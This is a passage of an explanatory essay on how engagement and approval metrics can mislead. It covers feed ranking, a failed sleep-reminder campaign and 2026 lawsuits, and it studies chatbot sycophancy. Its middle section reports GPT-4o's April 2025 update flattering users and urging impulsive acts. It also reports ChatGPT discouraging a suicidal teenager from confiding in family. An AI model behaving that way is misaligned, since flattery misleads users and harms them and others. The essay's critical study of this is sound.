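An article with a quality of 2 can include up to 3 units of tricks before readers give up on it. With all 3, its engagement is 5 and the reader's gain is 0. A rival with a quality of 3 and 4 units of tricks can beat it with an engagement of 7, but the reader's gain is still 0. Competition raises quality, but it raises tricks just as fast, because the winning article always has as many tricks as readers will tolerate. If the platform picked articles at random, nobody would have a reason to add quality or tricks, and an article with neither would give the reader a gain of 1.

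In the full model, too, engagement-based ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendations. Immorlica and colleagues also show that articles with more tricks tend to be higher quality, and they find the same correlation in Twitter data, so a platform can't identify clickbait just by looking for poor work. Making tricks harder to use can even lower the average quality of what people consume. The example partly explains why, since creators use quality in part to make readers put up with tricks, and a creator who uses fewer tricks needs less of it.

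The company may lose as well, because in the model, ranking by quality would produce more engagement than ranking by engagement does once creators have adapted. These results show what can happen under the model's assumptions. Whether a real platform does worse than random selection depends on how much effort tricks take and how much they annoy people. On a platform with millions of posts, random selection would also fail to match people with subjects they care about, a disadvantage the example leaves out.

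### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

The ranking system also adapts, since it learns from what users do. The experiment that Luo and colleagues analyse shows how this can defeat an attempt to help users. In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users ran a campaign against late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these videos' ranking scores for a random 10 per cent of users until it had shown each of them one.

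Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the first group, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. The effects outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher after eight weeks.

Only 18 per cent of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the others. If the campaign affected people only by showing them a reminder, the reminder must have almost doubled late-night use among those who saw it, a startling effect for a video of under 30 seconds. Comparing the two groups directly doesn't require this assumption, and is enough to show that the campaign failed at its stated purpose.

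The researchers think the system had been underestimating how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it had little data to correct the estimate. When the campaign showed these users a celebrity, they responded, and the system learned to recommend more content of that kind. For the next eight weeks, games' share of their recommendations was about 4 per cent higher than in the control group, and books' share was about 2 per cent lower (relative to each category's usual share). The categories that rose most were generally those that fans of celebrity videos had already been seeing before the campaign.

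Luo and colleagues could not look inside the algorithm, so they tested this explanation against others. Viewing of the app's live streams did not rise, as it should have if the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app. Users also became more likely to watch almost everything the system offered them, whereas advertising for celebrity content should have especially increased their viewing of related videos. The researchers take this broad increase as a sign of better recommendations, but accept that advertising may have played some part.

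An A/B test scored by engagement would have counted this campaign as a success. It is harder to say whether users were worse off, because the experiment didn't measure sleep or how people felt. Some may have found videos they enjoyed. But the platform had presented the campaign as a way to reduce unhealthy late-night use, and by that standard it made things worse. It could still have passed a check that counted only how many people saw the reminders.

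### What courts and regulators have found

Several juries and regulators considered the design of feeds in 2026. In March, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex" and that nobody can link it to a single app. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and both companies have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

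The verdict is about one person and rests on the civil standard of "more likely than not". It also concerns more than ranking. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which loads new posts for as long as someone keeps scrolling. The verdict doesn't settle whether a feed that ranked posts with different weights would have harmed her less.

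A New Mexico jury ruled against Meta the day before, finding thousands of violations and setting a penalty of $375 million. The state had accused Meta of knowingly damaging children's mental health and of hiding evidence that adults were sexually exploiting children through its apps. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that in August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Meta disputes the verdict. Because the case was partly about concealment and exploitation, the size of the penalty is weak evidence of how much harm engagement ranking did.

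The largest case ended in August, when Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from American states and territories less than ten days into a trial in Oakland. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing. About $5 billion depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Because there was no verdict, the states' claim that Meta deliberately designed features to addict children remains an allegation. Meta also settled with the plaintiff in a second Los Angeles case during jury selection, which left Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

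Under the agreement with the states, Meta must let teenagers choose a chronological feed without personalised recommendations, and must hide like counts from them by default. It doesn't have to remove infinite scroll. The experiments with chronological feeds suggest that teenagers who switch will probably use the apps less, but those experiments studied adults and mainly measured political attitudes. An independent auditor will check whether Meta makes the changes. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit organisation, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents may never find out whether the changes worked.

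The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their design. The European Commission, which enforces the act, said in February that TikTok's infinite scroll and other features appeared to break the law by putting users into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called this "categorically false". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU* that the Commission made a similar finding in July about autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram, and that it could lead to a fine of up to $12 billion.

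In November, the European Commission made a further finding, about how TikTok ranks videos in its "For You" feed. The feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes these "rabbit holes" as a danger to mental health, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. All three findings are preliminary. The companies can contest them, and the Commission has not yet decided whether either company broke the law.

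## What happened when chatbots were tuned to user approval?

A feed selects from posts people have already written, but a chatbot writes its own answers. If a company tunes the chatbot to win approval, it can learn to tell each user what they want to hear.

OpenAI relied heavily on user approval when it trained GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers and asked which they preferred, and the company used their choices in training. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", the Wall Street Journal reports in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Early versions trained heavily on such signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked the model very much. That alone doesn't mean anyone was worse off, since a pleasant answer has some value too.

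### The update of April 2025

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI says in its post-mortem that engineers often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One of these was the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken its main reward signal.

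Two changes that are harmless alone can together favour flattery. In an invented example, a user asks whether to quit a job to start a doubtful business, and the training process scores possible answers out of 10. The main signal counts for 65 per cent of the combined score and predicted approval for 35 per cent.

| Answer | Main signal | Predicted approval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 4 | 6.6 |
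| Flattering | 5 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Flattering, with details from memory | 5 | 10 | 6.75 |

The candid answer scores higher than the flattering one by 6.6 to 5.7 when the chatbot has the approval signal but no memory, and by 8 to 5 when it has memory but no approval signal. When it has both, it can tailor its praise to the user's life story, and the flattering answer scores higher. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a general effect. The post-mortem doesn't report any test that removed one change at a time, so it doesn't establish that the combination caused the sycophancy.

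The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, not ordinary ones such as someone asking for business advice. Only the expert testers' doubts weighed against the good A/B results. OpenAI decided to launch, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

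The update began to reach users on Thursday 24 April, and everyone had it by Friday. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

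OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish each update's known limitations. It admitted that it had paid too little attention to how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

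### What reporters found

In November 2025 the New York Times published the investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. Their account differs from OpenAI's post-mortem in two places. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. The disagreement may be about what counts as flagging. OpenAI also blamed a combination of changes, while the reporters write that staff traced the fault to one cause, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked.

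Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, recalled that when OpenAI began tracking usage closely in early 2023, some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. The company later paid attention to how often users came back. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended this, saying that OpenAI aims for "healthy engagement" and that return visits show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

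The April update is a counterexample from OpenAI's own records. More people came back to it, yet the company withdrew it within days because of how it responded to users. Most users may not have disliked the update, since the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical, and people in the A/B test had preferred its answers.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI after he died by suicide in April 2025. ChatGPT had periodically suggested that he call a crisis line but had also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

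These cases can't show how often such harm happens, or what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. The April update also can't be responsible for all of them, because it was in use for only a few days. The reporters describe a chatbot that agreed too readily throughout the spring and summer, including in the March version that OpenAI restored.

### Why approval rewards flattery

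Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, and half of them were mostly to blame. A candid chatbot tells those 50 so. Only 20 of them approve of the answer, along with 45 of the 50 who were mostly in the right, so the approval rate is 65 per cent. A flattering chatbot tells everyone they were right, and 90 per cent approve. But only 10 of the people at fault apologise after the flattering advice, compared with 30 after the candid advice.

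The ratings can't reflect this harm, because people give them before they have spoken to their friends. Some of the harm also falls on the friends, who don't rate the chatbot. Even a conscientious user may be unable to rate the answer well, because people who ask whether they were wrong are unsure themselves and so can't reliably judge the reply.

Training then amplifies the problem. A reward model trained on such ratings will learn that agreement predicts approval. As in the overoptimisation experiments, a chatbot can exploit that pattern far beyond the cases where agreeing was a good answer. Counting return visits after a week might not help either, if people go back to chatbots that took their side.

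### Experiments on flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily chatbots take the user's side and how this affects people. The researchers collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the forum had decided they were. Eleven AI models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average. The researchers also gave the models thousands of statements about doing something potentially harmful, such as lying about when some documents were sent. When the models took a clear position, they endorsed the action 47 per cent of the time.

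A forum's verdict can be morally wrong, but Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they asked other people to judge the posts. The tests ran between March and August 2025, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so the models are old by now.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the poster in a dispute where the forum had blamed the poster, then read a reply that took either their side or the forum's. One of these also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-round live chat. The table gives the effect of an agreeing reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on 1-to-7 scales.

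| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Real dispute, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the replies caused these differences. The replies that people rated more highly and were more willing to return to also left them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an agreeing one.

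A warm tone did not significantly change how people judged the dispute. People trusted a reply less if they thought it came from an AI, but this did not significantly reduce its influence on their judgement, so a label reminding users that they are talking to a machine would probably not protect them. Many described the agreeing chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

The experiments don't show how participants would have felt if they had asked nobody. In the live chat, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They didn't include a neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. That isn't always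 an improvement, because the real disputes were deliberately ambiguous and some participants who were told they were wrong may have been right.

The study also measured people's intentions just after the conversation. It did not track whether they later made up with the other person, which would be a more direct measure of their welfare.

### Do people come to depend on chatbots?

A single conversation can't show whether someone is becoming dependent on a chatbot. In late 2024, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab began two linked studies of longer use.

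In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to label more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, such as seeking support or using affectionate language, without anyone reading them. They compared a random sample of people who talked to ChatGPT by voice with people who had, on at least one day, been among the 1,000 heaviest users of that feature. Most people's conversations were neutral or practical, and a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Among the 4,076 people who answered a survey, the heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in either group did.

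In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People with the engaging voice spent 6.16 minutes a day with the chatbot, 42 per cent more than the 4.35 minutes spent by people using text. Because assignment was random, this increase is an effect of the design, and a company that measured success by minutes of use would count it as an improvement.

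After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who used either of the chatbot's voices were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who typed. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their topics freely. The differences were small, with estimates for loneliness of 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. They are also less clearly causal, because the type of chatbot affected how long people talked, so comparing people who talked for the same time partly undoes the random assignment.

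More worryingly, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for how they were at the start. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Heavy use may have isolated them, or people whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole study, but every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't rule out other causes, such as the holidays. The experiment that blocked people's AI assistants for two weeks is better evidence that using them adds to loneliness, though the effect was small.

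The two studies also show that usage records can mislead about what makes conversations emotional. Phang and colleagues found that, in ordinary use, most signs of emotion appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when Fang and colleagues assigned people to voice or text at random, the text conversations were more emotional. The studies differed in other ways, but a likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

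Dependence is a bigger concern with companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. Only 12 per cent of participants named companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51 per cent described their favourite chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 people who shared their chat histories, 93 per cent had at least one companion-like conversation. A company that only asked users their main reason for using the service would have badly underestimated how many wanted companionship.

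People who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, except those who mainly wanted companionship. Companionship users also reported lower well-being than other users with the same intensity of use. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point of intensity went with 0.30 more well-being for other users, but the figure for companionship users was 0.31 lower, or close to zero. The result for other users seems to support the case for engagement, but it needs some caution because the intensity scale asked about feeling connected to the chatbots as well as about time. In the chat histories, intensity had no significant link with well-being, while companionship still went with lower well-being.

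People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign that it made up for the lack of those relationships. Companionship users who were more willing to confide in the chatbot also had lower well-being, whereas confiding in other people is usually associated with higher well-being. The researchers suggested two explanations: chatbots can't confide in return, and they may respond badly to emotional disclosures (Stanford University, 2026).

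All of these findings are correlations from a survey at one point in time. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes further than the data. Unhappy people may be more likely to look for a companion, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with other people. This would fit the idea that chatbots crowd out friends, but it doesn't prove that companionship causes the lower well-being.

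### What the companies test now

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, agreed less readily and challenged delusional thinking. On OpenAI's targeted tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5 per cent with GPT-4o to under 6 per cent. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these improvements after the April failure don't show how ChatGPT behaves today.

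Outside researchers also found improvements. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises much better but still did poorly when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

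OpenAI now also looks for emotional reliance. In its 2025 analysis of conversations, 0.15 per cent of users showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time. According to Georgetown Law (2025), OpenAI promised to define such problems, start measuring them, validate its approach with mental health professionals, reduce the risks, and then keep measuring. PCWPlus reports that a year later the company was still working with outside experts on excessive emotional dependence.

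Some users did not want the change because they found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and the same message linked to the memo with the target for daily users. OpenAI let people choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "candid". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took account of people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In February 2026, a small group of these users were still begging Altman not to shut GPT-4o down.

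A chatbot can be made warmer for these users without becoming more sycophantic. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a chatbot's agreement changed how people judged a dispute, but a warm tone did not. The experiments didn't address whether warmth makes people more attached to a chatbot.

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, had a test for sycophancy as early as 2022. In 2026 it published an analysis, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Another AI system checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the conversations overall, but in 25 per cent about relationships and 38 per cent about spirituality.

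Anthropic's 9 per cent isn't comparable with OpenAI's 6 per cent, because the companies used different conversations and different definitions. The breakdown by subject is more useful because it shows that sycophancy was much more common than average in conversations about relationships, where it may also harm someone other than the user. Both companies' figures count sycophantic answers. To learn how many users acted on the advice and whether they regretted it, someone would have to follow up with the people who received those answers.

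## Why can good component scores and good averages hide a worse product?

The sycophancy figures from OpenAI and Anthropic each measure one aspect of a chatbot, averaged over many conversations. Companies judge most parts of their products by numbers like these. Such a number can be accurate and still be a poor guide to the whole product, because the product's parts affect one another and because an average can stay good while some users end up much worse off.

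### A better part in a worse system

On a shopping site, an upstream model might work out what a query means and pass the result to a downstream model, which ranks the products. Different teams often train such models separately. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) asked whether improving one model can make the whole system worse. They define a self-defeating improvement as a change that improves an upstream model's score on its own test but makes at least one downstream model perform worse, even after engineers retrain the downstream model on the new outputs. A decline without retraining would be less surprising, because unfamiliar inputs can make any model less accurate.

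To explain how this happens, Wu and colleagues compare four levels of error on the downstream task:

- E₀ is the lowest error that any model could achieve.
- E₁ is the lowest error possible for a model that works from the upstream model's output.
- E₂ is the lowest error possible if that model must also be of the type the engineers have chosen.
- E₃ is the error of the model they actually get from training.

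The avoidable error is then

E₃ − E₀ = (E₁ − E₀) + (E₂ − E₁) + (E₃ − E₂)

The terms on the right are the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. If upgrading the upstream model makes the downstream model worse, at least one of these must have grown.

The upstream error, E₁ − E₀, grows when the upgrade discards information the downstream task needs. If a model gets better at telling cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, a downstream model that uses its output to identify dog breeds will get worse.

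The downstream approximation error, E₂ − E₁, grows when the downstream model is too simple to use the better output. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a downstream model that can separate two classes of points only with a straight line. The upgrade puts the points closer to their true positions, but a straight line no longer separates them well.

The downstream estimation error, E₃ − E₂, grows when a suitable downstream model exists but training is less likely to find it. In another illustration, the downstream model can draw curves but has only six examples to learn from. Those are enough to find a good curve before the upgrade, but not to find the more complicated one it needs afterwards.

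If a downstream model combines two upstream models, its upstream error includes an upstream compatibility error, which arises because one upstream model isn't the best possible partner for the other. Suppose a map app averages two estimates of how long a journey will take, and their errors are exactly opposite. Whenever one estimate is three minutes too long, the other is three minutes too short. Each has an error variance of 9, but their average is always right. An engineer then replaces one estimator with a better one, whose errors have a variance of 1 and are independent of the other's. If the app gives the remaining old estimator a weight of w, the combined error has a variance of

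9w² + (1 − w)²

This is smallest at w = 0.1, where it is 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.9. The new estimator is far more accurate than the one it replaced, but the app used to be perfect and now makes mistakes even with the best possible weights.

This happens only when the two original errors have a strong negative correlation. If their correlation is ρ, the average of the two errors has a variance of 4.5(1 + ρ), which is below 0.9 only when ρ is below −0.8. Otherwise the new estimator helps or at least does no harm.

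An upgrade can also make two upstream models too similar, so the downstream model loses information it used to get from their differences. Wu and colleagues suggest this could happen with a model that predicts ad clicks and one that predicts purchases, because people can buy through an ad only after clicking on it.

### Finding cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues also produced self-defeating improvements in a system like one a self-driving car might use. Two side-by-side cameras photograph a street, and a model estimates each point's disparity, which is how far it shifts between the two pictures. Closer objects shift more, so the system can turn disparities into distances and build a three-dimensional picture. Separate detectors then look for cars and pedestrians in it.

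The researchers trained one disparity model to minimise errors in distance and another to minimise errors in disparity. The second model did better on their chosen measure, average disparity error, scoring 1.21 compared with 1.28. They trained separate detectors for each model. The table shows average precision, a score from 0 to 100, for two detector designs.

| Task and detector | Original disparity model | Improved disparity model | True disparities |
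|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Both car detectors got slightly worse, and one pedestrian detector got much worse. The other pedestrian detector's score hardly changed on this test but fell from 50.5 to 48.3 on one that viewed the scene from above. Better disparities can help, since perfect ones would raise every score by a wide margin, but these improved only for objects within 20 metres, where the error fell from 1.32 to 1.21. For objects further away, which included most of the cars, the error rose from about 1.1 to 1.2.

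The rise matters more than it seems because distance equals a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40, and an estimate of 39 puts it at 10.3 metres. An object 50 metres away has a disparity of 8, and an estimate of 7 puts it at 57 metres, but the test counts both mistakes as an error of 1.

This explanation can't fully account for the pedestrian results, because the researchers tested the detectors only on people within 20 metres, where the disparities had improved. But they had trained the detectors on people at all distances, and the noisier pictures of distant people apparently made it harder to learn what a person looks like. When they trained on nearby pedestrians alone, the improved disparity model gave better results than the original with both detectors. For Point-RCNN, however, this only brought the score back to 34.2,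 about what it had been before any changes.

Such reversals may not be common. Wu and colleagues note that improving an upstream model often improves the models downstream of it, and their experiment covers only one system and one collection of street scenes. But the experiment shows that a team can't assume a better upstream model will improve the models downstream, even if all of them are retrained.

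### From offline gains to results with users

*150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) describes what the travel site Booking.com learned from about 150 models that affected what customers saw. For models that classify or rank things, the paper compares each new version's gain in offline evaluation with its effect, in a randomised trial, on a business metric such as the share of visitors who book. Data Science Central gives the correlation as −0.1, so a bigger offline gain did not predict a bigger business gain.

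The models could still be useful. The summary *150 successful machine learning models* (2019) reports that machine-learning projects tended to bring higher returns than other successful projects at the company. Each comparison also started from a model that had proved its value in a trial, so the easiest gains may already have been made.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak connection. There may be no more value to gain from a task, or a model may have become good at attracting clicks that don't lead to bookings. People can also find a very accurate prediction unsettling. Often the old and new models agree in most cases. Motohashi's slides about the study, *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (2019), give the example of a model that is right 80 per cent of the time. A new version corrects half of the old one's mistakes but makes new ones in 5 per cent of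 cases. Accuracy rises to 85 per cent, but the two versions differ in only about 15 per cent of cases, and in a third of those the new one is worse.

A more accurate model can also be slower, which its accuracy score doesn't reflect. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its service by about 30 per cent, the share of visitors who booked fell by about 0.5 per cent. A more accurate model that adds such a delay helps the company only if its accuracy gains more bookings than the delay loses.

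The Booking.com results are from 2019, and later evidence is more mixed. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) reports a large live experiment at the German online shop OTTO. A single model served several groups of customers, with a different balance between offline metrics for each group. Some offline metrics moved with clicks, purchases after a click and the number of items sold. A company can therefore find useful offline metrics for a particular product if it checks them against live results.

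AI agents can now produce many offline gains, which makes such checks more important. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes agents that completed 636 experiments on an industrial recommender's models in about 25 days. In 560 of them, the changed model beat the existing one offline. The paper documents A/B results for five sets of changes, with gains in measures such as advertising spending and engagement. We can't assume that the other offline gains would all have carried over to users.

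Sometimes an offline score and a live result differ because the software doesn't run the model as intended. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes how LinkedIn's engineers found many bugs in the live system by scoring the same sessions offline and live and looking at the differences. They also found that leaving out many of the posts users had ignored made the offline score look better but agree less with live results.

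A feature's own score can also improve while the rest of the product gets worse. One booking site promotes listings that guests can reserve instantly, but only in searches that return enough of them. *A Smart Instant Book Filter Model based on Dual-Objective Optimization* (2026) reports that as designers lowered this minimum, the ranking score for instant bookings kept rising, but the score for all bookings rose at first and then fell because the site had begun to promote low-quality listings. Someone who looked only at the instant-booking score would have kept lowering the minimum.

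Clicks on one part of a page can mislead in the same way. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes twelve mistakes that people at Microsoft repeatedly made when reading A/B tests. In one test, Microsoft changed a button on the MSN home page so that it opened a mail program instead of webmail. Clicks on the button rose by 28 per cent, and clicks on the button next to it by 27 per cent. The researchers believe people were clicking again because the button no longer did what they expected, and perhaps trying the one beside it to see whether that was broken too. Clicks on the mail button then fell day by day, and measures of satisfaction and return visits did not improve. Microsoft stopped the test early.

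### Systems built from several language models

Many newer products pass a task through several steps, with a language model planning, searching, writing or checking at each one. If step i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one step fails is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If a product depends on ten steps that are each 97 per cent reliable, all ten succeed 74 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰). Ten teams could each report an excellent score for their step while about one user in four gets a bad result. Raising one step to 99 per cent increases the overall success rate only to 75 per cent, and adding an eleventh step at 97 per cent to the original ten lowers it to 72 per cent.

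Real failures are seldom independent. The whole system could succeed up to 97 per cent of the time if every step fails on the same difficult requests, but only 70 per cent if no two steps ever fail on the same request. A later step may also repair an earlier mistake, which is the usual reason for adding a checker. The ten component scores are the same in all these cases, so they can't show which one applies.

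*The Future is Agentic* (2025) tested whether extra steps helped language models recommend items to typical users. A single request scored 0.720 on a standard measure of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, and a debate between two copies of the model scored 0.721. Having one copy rank the items and another evaluate the ranking lowered the score to 0.692 and cost about four times as much as a single request. When the model already does well, a checker has more chances to make a good answer worse than to correct a mistake.

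How the steps communicate can matter more than how many there are. Prajapati and Mohite (2026), in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, split school maths problems among five roles, all played by a small language model. The model got 75 per cent right when it answered directly. The five roles got 45 per cent right when they exchanged their work in a rigid data format, and 82 per cent when they used plain text. A simpler method, in which the model answers once and then revises, reached 86 per cent. But this method cut the share of programming tasks the model solved from 96 to 67 per cent.

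*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to a language model: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on its own work. On questions that require facts from several documents, a small model scored 0.177 with all five and 0.233 with tools alone. Liu repeated this comparison ten times with different random settings, and tools alone won eight times. The repeats matter because the best of many noisy results will usually beat the full set by luck.

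Most of the loss seems to have come from additions that were a poor fit for this model and task, although Liu attributes it to interference between the additions. A formula that gives each addition a fixed effect, regardless of which others are present, accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in the small model's scores. Planning, for example, lowered the score by 0.029 on average across the combinations. Some additions, however, helped in one combination and hurt in another.

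More capable models seem to lose less from added components. On the same questions, a larger model did best with tools and reflection. Claude Haiku 4.5 did about equally well with one added component or all five, so the other four added cost but almost no accuracy. These experiments mostly used small or older models, so the size of the losses may not apply to the strongest current models.

Improving one component at a time often works. In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) built systems from several language-model steps and chose the best model for each step. This raised accuracy by 5 to 70 per cent compared with using one model throughout. They prove that choosing the best model for each step gives the best whole system if the ranking of models for a step doesn't depend on which models do the other steps, and a better choice for one step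 never makes another step worse. They acknowledge that real systems don't always meet these conditions.

One of their tests also shows why component scores are still needed. A system had to find the right problem in a table of 200 entries and then solve it by working out whether 10.9 is larger than 10.11. Claude 3.5 always found the right problem but could get the comparison wrong, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the other way round. Using each model for its stronger step gave perfect accuracy. But a search that changed the model for one step at a time and scored only the final answers got stuck on a poor combination. If the solving step gives wrong answers, a better finding step can't improve the final score. A team that ignored component scores could therefore reject a change it needed.

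### A good average and a badly harmed minority

Suppose a product makes 97 per cent of its users slightly better off, by 1 unit of welfare each, while the other 3 per cent lose 50 units each. If everyone who gains approves, approval is 97 per cent. Mean welfare changes by

0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 50 = −0.53

The approval rate counts everyone equally, however much they gained or lost, so it would still be 97 per cent if the other 3 per cent lost 500 units.

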